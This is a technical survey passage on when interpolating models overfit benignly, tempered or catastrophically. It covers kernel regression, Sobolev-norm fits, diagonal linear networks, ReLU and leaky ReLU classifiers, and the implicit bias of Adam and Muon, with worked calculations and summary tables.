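The features of a general kernel can be chosen to be uncorrelated. Each feature is then √λᵢψᵢ(x), where ψᵢ is an eigenfunction with mean square 1, and the λᵢ serve as the covariance eigenvalues. The explicit formula, the split of the error into lost signal and absorbed noise, and the effective ranks all carry over from linear regression.

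Independence does not carry over to kernel features, which can also have very heavy tails. Barzilai and Shamir (2023), in *Generalization in Kernel Regression Under Realistic Assumptions*, give the example of the kernel exp(−3(x − x′)²/8) with standard Gaussian inputs in one dimension, where the cube root of E|ψᵢ|³ grows at least like e^(i/4) although every ψᵢ has mean square 1. They replace independence with a weaker condition, that the summed squares of the features in a block stay within a constant factor of their average at every input. Kernels that depend only on ⟨x, x′⟩ satisfy this condition on a sphere. The paper's bound on the noise absorbed then has the familiar form σ²(k/n + n/R_k), times a factor that is constant if the kernel matrix of the tail is close to a multiple of the identity.

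The spectrum can also no longer be chosen freely, because the kernel and the input distribution determine it. For any bounded kernel, the eigenvalues have a finite sum. Bartlett and colleagues found benign overfitting mostly in high but finite dimension, and a fixed kernel with infinitely many features falls outside that setting. Letting the input dimension grow with n is one way to recover something similar.

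### Inputs whose dimension grows with the sample

Liang and Rakhlin (2018), in *Just Interpolate*, studied kernels of the form h(⟨x, x′⟩/d), with a smooth nonlinear h, when d grows in proportion to n. The inputs are linear transformations of vectors with independent coordinates. For two different inputs, ⟨x, x′⟩/d is close to zero, where h is nearly linear. For an input paired with itself, ⟨x, x⟩/d is close to t, the average variance per coordinate. The kernel matrix is therefore close to that of a linear model, plus a constant in every entry, plus an extra

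γ = h(t) − h(0) − h′(0)t

on the diagonal. This extra acts as a ridge penalty that comes from the curvature of h. For h(u) = e^(2u), it is 4.4 at t = 1 and 0.02 at t = 0.1, and for a linear h it is zero.

Their bound on the excess risk has a noise term, which shrinks as the implicit penalty grows, and a signal term, which tends to grow with it. They computed both terms for three covariance spectra with d = 100 and n = 500. The noise term fell from 14.3 to 0.19 and the signal term rose from 0.08 to 1.6 between the fastest-decaying spectrum and the flattest. Both terms can vanish if the inputs are close to low-dimensional. For example, if a fraction ε of the coordinates have variance 1 and the rest have variance 0, the noise term is of order σ²εd/n and the signal term is of order ε.

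Liang and Rakhlin also ran kernel ridge regression on pairs of digits from MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. For nearly all pairs, the test error was lowest with no penalty. But MNIST has few wrong labels, so this is weak evidence about the effect of fitting noise.

Barzilai and Shamir let n grow like d^τ for any τ that is not a whole number, with inputs uniform on a sphere and a kernel that depends only on ⟨x, x′⟩. The eigenfunctions are then polynomials, and those of the same degree have the same variance. There are about d of degree 1 and about d²/2 of degree 2. With n = d^1.5, the polynomials of degree at most 1 form the signal block, and the far more numerous ones of higher degree absorb the noise. For d = 100 and n = 1,000, ignoring constants, estimating the 101 signal weights adds about 0.1σ² to the test error, and spreading the noise over at least 5,049 other weights adds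 at most about 0.2σ². For d = 10,000 and n = 1,000,000, these contributions fall to about 0.01σ² and 0.02σ².

The error from noise is largest when n is close to the number of polynomials of some degree, and smallest when τ is halfway between two such peaks. Barzilai and Shamir's simulations show the same repeated rises and falls.

When n = d^τ, the fit learns only the part of the target with degree at most τ. Learning a target such as x₁x₂ requires n to grow faster than d², so with n = d^1.5 the fit learns none of it. Overfitting is therefore benign only for polynomial targets of degree at most τ, and the excess risk for other targets does not go to zero.

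### The Laplace kernel in fixed dimension

Interpolation with the Laplace kernel e^(−c‖x−x′‖) is inconsistent in any fixed odd dimension d, whatever the width 1/c. Rakhlin and Zhai (2018) proved this in *Consistency of Interpolation with Laplace Kernels is a High-Dimensional Phenomenon* for noise of ±1, a smooth target that is not identically zero, and inputs in the unit ball whose density lies between two positive constants. With probability at least 1 − O(1/√n), the excess risk exceeds a positive constant for every c at once, so choosing c after seeing the data does not help. They expect the same result in even dimensions.

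The proof covers every kernel width by treating wide and narrow kernels separately. Neighbouring training points lie about n^(−1/d) apart. If the kernel is at least about that wide, the minimum-norm fit cannot change much over a small fraction of this distance. Its error of size 1 at a training point therefore persists in a ball whose volume is of order 1/n, and n such balls have constant total volume. If the kernel is much narrower, the fit falls back towards zero between training points and loses a fixed fraction of the target.

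*On the Inconsistency of Kernel Ridgeless Regression in Fixed Dimensions* (Beaglehole, Belkin and Pandit, 2022) extended the conclusion to a broad class of kernels that depend only on x − x′. The result again holds for any width, with training inputs at fixed rather than random positions.

### From the spectrum to the limiting error

Inconsistency leaves open whether the error settles at a constant or grows without limit. Mallinar, Simon and colleagues (2022), in *Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic*, answered this from the spectrum alone, using a formula for the test error that statistical physicists and others had derived. For an interpolator it reads

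test error ≈ n/(n − ∑Lᵢ²) · (σ² + ∑(1 − Lᵢ)²vᵢ²), with Lᵢ = λᵢ/(λᵢ + κ).

Here vᵢ is the target's coefficient on ψᵢ, Lᵢ is the share of it that the fit keeps, and κ is the number for which the Lᵢ sum to n. As n grows, κ goes to zero and the fit learns the whole target under mild conditions, so the limiting error is σ² times the first factor.

Take λᵢ = 1/i². For large n, integrals approximate the sums:

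1. The sum of the Lᵢ is about ∫ dx/(1 + κx²) = π/(2√κ), where x runs from 0 to infinity. Setting this equal to n gives √κ = π/(2n).
2. The sum of the Lᵢ² is about ∫ dx/(1 + κx²)² = π/(4√κ), which is n/2.
3. The first factor is n/(n − n/2) = 2, so the test error tends to 2σ² and the excess risk to σ².

For λᵢ = i^(−α) with any α > 1, the test error tends to ασ². Mallinar and colleagues obtained this after complicated terms cancelled, and suspected there was a simpler route. Integration by parts is one. With L = 1/(1 + κx^α), it gives ∫ L dx = α ∫ L(1 − L) dx. The integral on the left is n and the one on the right is n − ∑Lᵢ², so their ratio, which multiplies σ² in the limiting test error, is α.

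Mallinar and colleagues used the formula to prove that overfitting is catastrophic if the variances fall at least as fast as i^(−log i). For λᵢ = 1/(i log^α i) with α > 1, the formula gives benign overfitting, in agreement with Bartlett and colleagues. The table lists the consequences for inputs of fixed dimension d.

| Kernel | Decay of the variances | Limit of the excess risk |
|---|---|---|
| Laplace | i^(−(d+1)/d) | σ²/d |
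| Neural tangent kernel of a ReLU network, inputs on a sphere | i^(−(d+1)/d) | σ²/d |
| Gaussian | e^(−i^(2/d)) | infinite |

No well-known kernel, including the neural tangent kernel that describes the training of an infinitely wide network, has feature variances that decay slowly enough for benign overfitting in fixed dimension. *Conditional KRR* (2026) studies kernel ridge regression that leaves k chosen features unpenalised. If these features carry the whole signal and the penalty on the others is fixed, the fit recovers the signal with an error of order σ²(k + 1)/n while memorising part of the noise. The remaining error from noise vanishes if the variances of the other features have the same slow decay, like 1/(i log^α i).

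The formula is not rigorous for real kernels, because it treats the eigenfunctions as independent Gaussian variables. For the cosine kernel, whose variances decay like 1/j², it predicts an excess risk of σ², but the fit joins the points by straight lines, which gives 2σ²/3. In one dimension, the Laplace fit also approaches straight lines as n grows. In simulations by Mallinar and colleagues, the test error with independent Gaussian features came close to ασ². For the Laplace kernel on spheres, the excess risk fell like 1/d, but they could not tell whether the constant in front was 1 or smaller.

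In *Characterizing Overfitting in Kernel Ridgeless Regression Through the Eigenspectrum*, Cheng, Lucchi and colleagues (2024) proved bounds in fixed dimension that support the same division between polynomial and exponential decay. They also found that independence of the features matters for guaranteeing tempered overfitting. Without assuming independence, Barzilai and Shamir proved a weaker result for polynomial decay, that the signal lost goes to zero and the noise absorbed cannot grow too quickly. In their simulation with a kernel from a three-layer network and inputs uniform on a disc, the median error from noise appeared to keep growing with n. Power-law kernels on spheres therefore probably show tempered overfitting, but this may fail for other input distributions.

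### Gaussian kernels

Medvedev, Vardi and Srebro (2024), in *Overfitting Behaviour of Gaussian Kernel Ridgeless Regression*, found that in fixed dimension the Gaussian kernel interpolator is never consistent, even if its width is tuned as n changes. If the noise is strong enough, it is always worse than predicting zero. They also characterised the overfitting for any rate at which d grows with n, and gave the first example of benign overfitting in which d grows more slowly than any power of n. These results rely on the same Gaussian approximation as those of Mallinar and colleagues, so they are also not rigorous for the actual kernel.

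Catastrophic overfitting may appear only at very large sample sizes. In simulations by Mallinar and colleagues, the Gaussian kernel's error began to grow at larger sample sizes when the dimension was higher. On a sphere in about 1,000 dimensions, the error had not begun to grow even with one million training points. The limit for fixed d can therefore be a poor guide to the error at realistic sample sizes.

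### Kernels with narrow spikes

A kernel with a single width must use the same shape to fit both the target and the noise. Adding a second, very narrow kernel to a smooth one separates the two tasks. The second kernel is ρ times a spike that equals 1 when x = x′ and is practically zero at the distance of the nearest neighbour. On the training set, it adds ρ to each diagonal entry of the kernel matrix, as a ridge penalty of ρ does. At a new input, it almost always adds nothing. The prediction is therefore that of ridge regression with the smooth kernel, except very close to each training point, where it moves sharply to the noisy label.

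The spikes must get narrower as n grows. For 1,000 points on an interval of length 1, spikes of width 10⁻⁶ cover 0.1% of the interval, so the noise they fit hardly affects the average error. In linear regression terms, the smooth kernel corresponds to the signal block and the spikes to the noise-fitting block.

Haas, Holzmüller and colleagues (2023), in *Mind the spikes*, proved that a sequence of such "spiky-smooth" kernels can overfit benignly in fixed dimension, with the error falling at the best possible rate. They also showed that benign overfitting is impossible in fixed dimension if the derivatives of the fit stay moderate. An interpolator therefore needs large derivatives, rather than high dimension, to overfit benignly. They extended the result to wide neural networks through the neural tangent kernel. The construction has limited practical use for regression, since ridge regression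 with the smooth kernel gives nearly the same predictions without the spikes.

### Convolutional kernels and the strength of a preference

A kernel method always minimises a Euclidean norm in its feature space, so we change the kernel instead of changing p. A kernel that gives large variance to a few features and none to most others strongly favours a particular structure, as the ℓ1 norm favours sparse weights. Aerni, Milanta and colleagues (2023) studied this in *Strong inductive biases provably prevent harmless interpolation*, using convolutional kernels, which combine coordinates nonlinearly only within a patch of neighbouring ones. The size of the patch is called the filter size, and a small filter size gives a strong preference for local structure.

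The inputs are random-sign vectors in d dimensions, n grows like a power of d, and the noise is Gaussian. The target is a product of a few neighbouring coordinates, and the filter size is d^β with β between 0 and 1. The theorem gives matching upper and lower bounds on the error of the interpolator and of ridge regression. The table applies the theorem to n = d², the target x₁x₂, and noise whose variance falls like n^(−0.3). Each entry is the exponent of n in the corresponding error.

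| β | Signal lost | Noise absorbed | Excess risk of the interpolator | Excess risk of the best ridge fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | −0.7 | −0.35 | −0.35 | −0.475 |
| 0.6 | −0.4 | −0.4 | −0.4 | −0.4 |
| 0.8 | −0.2 | −0.4 | −0.2 | −0.2 |

Interpolation is harmless in this example when β is at least 0.6, where the best ridge penalty does not improve the rate. Below 0.6, the ridge fit is strictly better.

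Counting features explains the exponents. About d^(1+β(m−1)) products of m coordinates fit within one filter. With β = 0.3, about d^1.9 of them have degree 4 and d^2.2 have degree 5. Both counts are close to the number of noisy labels, d², so the error from noise is only a factor of d^(−0.1) below σ². With β = 0.8, the counts for degrees 2 and 3 are d^1.8 and d^2.6, which are further from d². But the kernel then divides its variance among more products of two coordinates, so each has less, and the fit shrinks the product in the true function more.

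Aerni and colleagues also proved that, for filters below the threshold, the training error of the best ridge fit approaches σ², so it fits almost none of the noise. For filters above the threshold, its training error stays a constant factor below σ². The lowest test error then requires fitting part of the noise, because a penalty strong enough to prevent this would shrink the signal too much.

Their experiment used small convolutional networks in place of kernels. The networks were trained on 200 images of 32 × 32 pixels to tell circles from crosses, each at most 5 × 5 pixels. With clean labels, the smallest filter (5 × 5) gave the lowest test error. With 20% of the labels flipped, training to a perfect fit instead of stopping at the best time raised the test error for small filters but made no difference for large ones. At the best stopping time, networks with small filters had fitted none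 of the flipped labels, while those with large filters had fitted all of them. Training to a perfect fit still raised the test error for small filters when the networks had many more parameters, so a lack of parameters does not explain the effect.

These results extend the trade-off that Donhauser and colleagues proved for sparse linear models to nonlinear models. Donhauser and colleagues had already reported preliminary experimental evidence that the trade-off may matter for nonlinear interpolators.

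### Smoothness measured in other norms

Some ways of preferring smooth functions are not kernel methods. A Sobolev norm adds up the sizes of a function's derivatives up to order k, where the size of a derivative is the p-th root of the integral of |derivative|^p. For p = 2, minimising this norm is a kernel method, and the Laplace kernel in odd dimension d corresponds to k = (d + 1)/2. For other p there is no kernel and no explicit formula. Here p applies to the values of the derivatives across the input space, not to the weights on features.

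Karhadkar, Sietsema and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Overfitting in Sobolev Spaces*, proved in February 2026 that changing p does not make overfitting benign in fixed dimension. Their theorem covers every p from 1 up to but not including infinity, and every k between d/p and 1.5d/p. In three dimensions with p = 2, this allows k = 2, and with p = 1 it allows k = 4. The case p = 2 has no whole-number k in this range when d is 1, 2 or 4. The noise may vary with the input, and the density of the inputs must lie between two positive constants. The result also holds for fits that only roughly minimise the norm. If the norm is at most γ times the minimum, the excess risk is, with high probability, at least a constant times

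γ^(−pd/(kp−d)),

however large n is.

The proof resembles the argument of Rakhlin and Zhai for wide kernels:

1. Placing a separate smooth bump on each training point gives an explicit interpolator, which limits the minimum norm.
2. A constant fraction of the points have noisy labels and lie at least about n^(−1/d) from their neighbours.
3. A fit within the norm limit cannot leave the noisy value quickly at most of these points, so it is wrong in a ball of volume of order 1/n around each.

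In step 1, pairs of training points very close together need steep bumps. The upper limit on k keeps the variance of the bumps' total contribution to the norm finite, so this limit may come from the proof technique.

An interpolator can escape the bound by having a large norm, because the bound shrinks as γ grows. For d = 3 and k = p = 2, the exponent of γ is −6, so doubling the norm divides the guaranteed error by 64. The spiky-smooth fits of Haas and colleagues escape the bound because their narrow spikes have very large derivatives, which make their Sobolev norm exceed the minimum by a factor that grows with n.

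## Neural networks that fit noisy labels

In 2017, Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues gave random labels to the pictures in a standard image data set and trained ordinary deep networks on them. The networks fitted every random label, although the same architectures predicted well after training on the true labels. When only some of the labels were random, the networks still fitted them all, and their test error rose steadily with the share of random labels.

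These experiments prompted the research on benign overfitting, but the steady rise in error is closer to tempered overfitting. Mallinar and colleagues found the same pattern with inputs distributed uniformly over a sphere in ten dimensions, where the true label was always +1 and some training labels were randomly flipped. A three-layer network mislabeled new inputs at a rate almost proportional to the flip rate. Kornowski, Yehudai and Shamir (2023) took this experiment as their starting point in *From Tempered to Benign Overfitting in ReLU Neural Networks*.

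The linear theory applies directly only when training leaves a network's features fixed, as in the kernel limit of very wide networks or when only the last layer learns. *Towards an Understanding of Benign Overfitting in Neural Networks* (Li, Zhou and Gretton, 2021) analyses a two-layer ReLU network with a random, untrained first layer. A ReLU neuron outputs the larger of zero and a weighted sum of its inputs. With noisy inputs and d smaller than n, the excess risk of the minimum-norm fit can fall nearly as fast as 1/√n, but it rises again once the number of neurons exceeds order n². A single gradient step on the first layer changes the features mainly along a few directions, so the change is approximately low-rank. *A Transport Geometry of Benign Overfitting* (2026) shows that such low-rank changes alone cannot make benign overfitting harmful unless their rank is proportional to n.

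### Diagonal linear networks

A diagonal linear network is a linear model whose weights are written as wⱼ = uⱼ² − vⱼ² and trained by gradient descent on u and v. It can make the same predictions as ordinary linear regression, so any difference in fit must come from the training. *Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models* (Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues, 2020) derives the penalty that this training minimises when every uⱼ and vⱼ starts at the same value α and the steps are very small.

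The gradient for uⱼ is proportional to uⱼ itself, so training multiplies uⱼ by some factor e^(cⱼ) and vⱼ by e^(−cⱼ), where the vector c is a combination of the training inputs. The weight is then wⱼ = 2α² sinh(2cⱼ), and the vector with entries arcsinh(wⱼ/(2α²)) stays in the span of the inputs. Mirror descent has the same property for a potential with this gradient. A run that reaches a perfect fit therefore reaches the one that minimises

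Q(w) = α² ∑ q(wⱼ/α²), with q(z) = 2 − √(4 + z²) + z·arcsinh(z/2).

For weights far below α², Q is a multiple of the squared ℓ2 norm. For weights far above α², each one costs roughly |wⱼ| log(|wⱼ|/α²), which approaches a multiple of the ℓ1 norm as α goes to zero. On the one-point example with input (3, 4) and label 25, the network moves between the two known fits:

| Starting scale α | Fit |
|---|---|
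| 10 | (3.00, 4.00) |
| 1 | (2.73, 4.21) |
| 0.1 | (1.12, 5.41) |
| 0.01 | (0.38, 5.96) |
| 0.001 | (0.12, 6.16) |
| limit 0 | (0, 6.25) |

The solution approaches the minimum-ℓ1 fit slowly as α shrinks. If the smallest ℓ1 and ℓ2 norms of a fit are both 1, the theorem of Woodworth and colleagues guarantees a squared ℓ2 norm within 10% of the minimum for α above about 7, but an ℓ1 norm within 10% of the minimum only for α below e^(−10d). The example doesn't need α to be nearly that small, since α = 0.01 is enough.

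Starting from small weights also slows training. *Precise Dynamics of Diagonal Linear Networks* (2025) shows that the training loss falls exponentially, at a rate that decreases as α shrinks. Adding layers strengthens the bias toward sparse weights at a given α, and in the experiments of *Linear regression with overparameterized linear neural networks* (2025), networks with three or more layers also predicted better than shallower ones, especially with noisy labels.

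Woodworth and colleagues tested a sparse problem with isotropic Gaussian inputs and noise of variance 0.01. A small start needed a number of samples of order s log d to predict well, while a large start needed order d. With stronger noise, the ℓ1 limit is no longer the best choice. Take n = 10,000, d = 100,000,000, σ² = 1 and one true weight equal to 1, as in the earlier ℓp comparison. A rough calculation of the same kind, with Q in place of the ℓp norm, gives:

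| Starting scale α | Excess risk |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.00 |
| 0.001 | 0.09 |
| 0.0005 | 0.019 |
| 0.0002 | 0.008 |
| limit 0 (ℓ1) | 0.11 |

The best of these initializations has half the risk of the ℓ1.1 fit, which was 0.015. The noise-fitting weights are about 10⁻⁶ each, so at these scales Q behaves much like the ℓ2 norm on them and spreads the noise over many coordinates. The signal weight is far above α², where each extra unit adds only about log(1/α²) to Q. If α² is close to σ√n/d, the lost signal adds about σ² log²(1/α²)/n to the risk and the fitted noise adds about σ²n/d. For d = n², the total matches the minimax rate up to logarithmic factors, though no theorem establishes this for diagonal networks.

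### How the norms of the fit grow with the data

In *Closed-form ℓr norm scaling with data for overparameterized linear regression* (ICLR 2026), Zhang and Louis (2025) compared the size of the weights in diagonal networks and explicit minimum-ℓp fits. For the explicit fits, the ℓr norm levels off only if r is above 2(p − 1), and they proved that it then does so once n passes a transition point.

The transition occurs when the signal and the irrelevant coordinates contribute equally to the fit. In their approximation, each fitted weight is proportional to the (q − 1)-th power of the correlation between its column and the labels. This correlation grows like n for a true coordinate and like √n for an irrelevant one. With one true weight, the q-th powers of the correlations sum to about n^q for the signal and d·n^(q/2) for the rest, and the two are equal at n = d^(2/q). The ℓp fit of Donhauser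 and colleagues begins to keep the signal under the same condition. For d = 50,000, the transition is at about 7 points for p = 1.1, 1,400 for p = 1.5 and 28,000 for p = 1.9.

To carry this over to diagonal networks, Zhang and Louis matched each α to a value of p by comparing how fast Q and the ℓp norm grow as a vector of length 1 is spread over more coordinates. The values α = 0.00102, 0.0664 and 0.229 correspond to p = 1.1, 1.5 and 1.9. In experiments, networks trained starting from these values showed the same transitions and plateaus as the explicit fits, but this has not been proved. The match also ignores n, d and the noise. In the calculation above, α = 0.001 gives an excess risk of 0.09, six times that of the ℓ1.1 fit.

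The step size also affects the norm. With α = 0.00102 and noisy labels, a step size of 0.1 made the ℓ1.1 norm grow throughout the range of n that Zhang and Louis tested, whereas at 0.001 it rose and then relaxed towards a plateau. Without noise, the step size made almost no difference. *Mind the Drift* (2026) describes large steps as changing the effective starting scale, which then depends on the whole course of training.

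### Margins in homogeneous networks

Multiplying every weight of a ReLU network with L layers and no bias terms by c multiplies its output by c^L. Such networks are called homogeneous of degree L, and the margin theory of linear classifiers partly extends to them. Kaifeng Lyu and Jian Li, together with later work by Ji and Telgarsky, proved that gradient descent with infinitely small steps on the logistic or exponential loss converges in direction, provided that it classifies every training point correctly with a small enough loss at some moment. The limit is a KKT point of the problem

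minimise ‖θ‖₂² subject to yᵢ f(xᵢ; θ) ≥ 1 for every i,

where θ contains all the weights and f is the network's output. At a KKT point, θ is a sum of the gradients of yᵢf(xᵢ; θ) with coefficients λᵢ ≥ 0, and λᵢ is zero wherever yᵢf(xᵢ; θ) exceeds 1. For a linear model, only the maximum-margin classifier satisfies these conditions. A network can satisfy them at weights that are not even a local optimum, so proofs of good prediction must either cover every KKT point or assume more about where training ends.

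Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023), in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Classifiers and Leaky ReLU Networks from KKT Conditions*, covered every KKT point for one kind of network. It has two layers, fixed output weights of equal size, some positive and some negative, and leaky ReLU neurons, which multiply negative inputs by a slope h between 0 and 1 instead of setting them to zero. The training inputs must be nearly orthogonal. If they all have the same length, the square of that length must be at least 3n/h³ times the largest inner product between two of them.

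Under this condition the network classifies like a linear rule. Each neuron's output on a training point depends mainly on that point's coefficient, so it has the same sign as the product of the label and the neuron's output weight. All neurons with positive output weights therefore have the same weight vector a, and all those with negative output weights have the same vector b. Because the leaky ReLU is strictly increasing, the network's output is positive exactly when ⟨a, x⟩ > ⟨b, x⟩. The difference a − b is a multiple of ∑ λᵢyᵢxᵢ, in which the largest λᵢ is at most about 1/h² times the smallest. This sum is nearly proportional to the average of the labelled inputs yᵢxᵢ. As in the linear case, the network fits each noisy label through that point's own input vector, which hardly affects the network's output on other points.

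Frei and colleagues prove that overfitting is benign for two kinds of data and label-flip rates ν up to 0.49h², whatever the network's width or starting point.

- One coordinate has variance d^ρ with ρ between 1/2 and 1 and determines the label, and the other coordinates have variance 1. If d is at least of order n^(1/(1−ρ)), up to logarithms, the test error is at most ν plus a term of order d^(1/2−ρ).
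- The inputs come from k clusters with nearly orthogonal centres μ, and each cluster has one clean label. The theorem requires n to exceed a constant times k² log k and d to exceed a constant times both n‖μ‖² and n² log n, and it requires ‖μ‖ to be well above k√(log(nk)). If all centres have equal length, the test error is at most ν + exp(−cn‖μ‖⁴/(k²d)).

Ignoring constants and logarithms, the first case needs a d of about 10⁸ when ρ = 0.75 and n = 100, and the error term is then about 0.01. The limit on ν arises because a point with a flipped label can receive up to about 1/h² times the weight of a correctly labeled one. The limit is 12% for h = 0.5 and 0.5% for h = 0.1. The theorem does not cover ordinary ReLU neurons, for which h = 0.

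A linear classifier would have done as well on these data. In *Noisy Interpolation Learning with Shallow Univariate ReLU Networks*, Joshi, Vardi and Srebro (2024) point out that the earlier theory of interpolating networks generally dealt with high-dimensional inputs that a linear model could also fit, and that the networks behaved like linear models on them.

### Minimum-norm networks on a line

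Joshi and colleagues studied a case where the network can't behave like a linear model. The inputs are random points between 0 and 1, and the labels are a smooth function of the input plus noise. The predictor is the two-layer ReLU network with the smallest ℓ2 weight norm that fits the labels exactly. The network also includes a linear term that does not count towards the norm.

This ℓ2 norm acts like an ℓ1 norm on the function. A neuron a·max(0, wx + b) bends the function by |aw| at the point t = −b/w, and a² + w² + b² is at least 2|aw|√(1 + t²). The minimum-norm network therefore minimises the sum of its bends, each weighted by √(1 + t²), and uses few of them. If joining the training points with straight lines would bend the function in the same direction at two neighbouring points, the network may instead extend the lines on either side until they meet between those points, overshooting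 the labels.

Joshi and colleagues measure the test error by the average of |prediction − label|^b and find that the type of overfitting depends on b:

- for b between 1 and 2, excluding 2, it is tempered, with a limit of at most a constant times 1/(2 − b) times the error of the true function;
- for b ≥ 2, which includes the squared error, the test error goes to infinity.

A short calculation reproduces the threshold. An overshoot of height H needs a steep line on both sides, so both neighbouring gaps must be about H times shorter than usual. Random spacing produces this with probability of order 1/H². The average of H^b is therefore finite only for b < 2, and it grows like 1/(2 − b) as b approaches 2. The same calculation suggests that the squared error grows only like log n. On an evenly spaced grid no gap is unusually short, and Joshi and colleagues prove that overfitting is tempered for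 every b.

The error averaged over training sets is infinite even for b = 1, because the network extends the line through the first two training points to the edge of the interval, and these points are occasionally very close together. But the error is still tempered with high probability over the training set. These results concern the minimum-norm network, and it is not well understood which fit gradient descent reaches in regression with ReLU networks.

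### From tempered to benign as the dimension grows

Classification depends only on the sign of the output, so the height of an overshoot hardly matters. Kornowski and colleagues studied two-layer ReLU networks with bias terms, trained on data whose clean label is +1 everywhere and whose observed labels are flipped at rate ν. For inputs on a line and large n, the network at any KKT point of the margin problem misclassifies, relative to the clean label, a fraction of inputs between cν⁵ and C√ν, whatever its width.

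The lower bound comes from the roughly ν⁵n runs of five neighbouring flipped points. In each run, the network must be negative on at least one whole interval between neighbours, which has length about 1/n. The upper bound holds because only about νn pairs of neighbours have different labels, which limits how complicated the network can be. If training reaches a local optimum of the margin problem and not just a KKT point, the error is proportional to ν, as it is for a rule that copies the label of the nearest training point.

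Overfitting is benign in high dimension. If the inputs are uniform on a sphere whose dimension d is a suitable power of n, the error of a network with a nearly maximal margin falls exponentially in d. With further assumptions on the noise and the width, the same holds for every KKT point. A single neuron with a suitable bias can be made to respond only to inputs near one training point with a flipped label. The share of the sphere whose inner product with a given unit vector exceeds 1/2 is at most e^(−d/8), or about 4 in a million for d = 100. On a line, the nearest neighbour is only about 1/n away, which doesn't leave this much space around a flipped point.

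The bias terms are essential, because Kornowski and colleagues show that overfitting can be catastrophic without them. For example, Frei and colleagues show that on nearly orthogonal inputs, a leaky ReLU network without biases classifies like a linear rule through the origin. If the inputs lie on a sphere and the clean label is always +1, such a rule is wrong on half of the sphere. In experiments at intermediate dimensions, Kornowski and colleagues saw a gradual change from tempered to benign overfitting.

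Benign overfitting also occurs in some convolutional networks and attention models when the data are high-dimensional. Yuan Cao and colleagues proved this in 2022 for a two-layer convolutional network with smoothed activations, using inputs made of a signal patch and a noise patch, with no flipped labels. Kou and colleagues extended the result to ReLU activations and flipped labels in 2023. In 2024, Magen and colleagues showed that a single attention head, the component that lets a transformer weight the parts of its input, can fit noisy labels benignly after two steps of gradient descent if the signal is strong enough relative to the noise.

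### Adam and Muon on networks

In linear models, Adam without its stability constant favours the ℓ∞ margin. *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* (Gronich and Vardi, 2026) extended this to networks and also covered Muon, an optimiser that averages the gradient of each weight matrix and then sets all singular values of the average to 1. Muon favours the margin measured by the largest spectral norm of any layer. The spectral norm of a weight matrix is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector.

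Both results concern KKT points and assume that the direction of the weights converges to a KKT point with a positive margin. The network must be a smooth function of its weights, which excludes ordinary ReLU networks. The step sizes must shrink faster than t^(−(1−1/L)), but their sum must still diverge. For ten layers (L = 10), they must shrink faster than t^(−0.9), which is much faster than in ordinary training.

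In November 2026, Gronich and Vardi (2026), in *Watch Your Step*, showed that the schedule decides the outcome. For step sizes t^(−a), the boundaries depend on the number of layers:

| Layers L | No fixed margin | ℓ∞ margin if the gradients settle in a direction with no zero entries | ℓ∞ margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | a < 0 | 0 ≤ a ≤ 1/2 | a > 1/2 |
| 3 | a < 1/6 | 1/6 ≤ a ≤ 2/3 | a > 2/3 |
| 10 | a < 0.4 | 0.4 ≤ a ≤ 0.9 | a > 0.9 |

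A constant step size, a = 0, falls in the first range for every network with more than two layers. For deep linear networks in that range, they prove that there is no norm whose margin Adam always favours. For a network with one neuron per layer, they choose two training points for which the limiting direction varies continuously with the starting weights.

The cause is the running average of squared gradients that scales Adam's steps. This average decays at a rate set by the parameter β₂. If the step size shrinks slowly, the training loss decays exponentially at about half that rate, whatever the exact schedule. For the usual β₂ = 0.999, the loss halves roughly every 1,400 steps. The outputs then grow in proportion to t and the weights like t^(1/L), so the ratio of the current gradient to its running average must shrink like t^(−(1−1/L−a)). If this exponent is below −1/2, new gradients change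 the relative sizes of the averages by only a finite total amount, so these sizes converge to values that depend on the training history. Adam then behaves like gradient descent with a fixed scale for each weight, and favours a weighted ℓ2 margin whose weighting differs from run to run.

These theorems describe late training without the stability constant. At the rate above, the loss would fall to 10⁻⁸, the constant's default value, after about 37,000 steps. The theorems also do not cover test error.

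### Choosing a fitting network at random

The optimiser may matter less than these results suggest. *Deep lifts* (Madhow and Wang, 2026) analyses a learner that picks the weights of a ReLU network uniformly at random from all bounded choices that fit the training data to a given precision. If a small network of width w and depth k generates the labels, and the trained network has width W and depth D, the probability of a wrong prediction on a new input is at most of order wkWD/n, up to logarithmic factors.

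The argument compares volumes of weight settings. A large volume of settings makes the large network compute the same function as the small one, since neurons that always output zero can have arbitrary outgoing weights. A network that errs on a fraction t of inputs fits n clean labels with probability at most about e^(−tn), so for large n the good networks take up more volume than the bad ones that fit the labels.

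When an adversary corrupts m of the labels, the bound becomes W(wD + m)k/n, up to logarithms. Madhow and Wang prove this by attaching to the small network a part that adds a narrow spike at each corrupted point. For a fixed architecture, the error goes to zero if m/n does and the network is large enough to hold the spikes. If noise corrupts a constant fraction ε of the labels, they obtain a bound of order Wε at suitable sample sizes, for networks whose depth grows with n. This resembles tempered overfitting, but the bound is weak, since it reaches 1 with W = 100 and ε = 1% and eventually grows like log n. Madhow and Wang acknowledge that no one can run this learner in practice.

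### What is proved and what is analogy

| Step from linear model to network | Status |
|---|---|
| A network with fixed features is a linear model | exact, though the risk bounds need conditions on the features |
| Gradient descent on a diagonal network minimises Q | proved for very small steps that reach a perfect fit |
| Diagonal networks predict like minimum-ℓp fits | analogy, supported by experiments on norms |
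| Gradient descent on a homogeneous classifier reaches a KKT point | proved once it fits the training data |
| That KKT point has the maximum margin | false in general |
| Leaky ReLU networks overfit benignly | proved for nearly orthogonal inputs, where they classify linearly |
| Adam and Muon favour the margins known from linear models | proved for some step-size schedules, assuming convergence in direction; false for Adam with constant steps and more than two layers |
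| Those margins lead to good predictions on noisy labels | the theorems on Adam and Muon do not address it |
| Gradient descent on ReLU regression finds the minimum-norm network | open |
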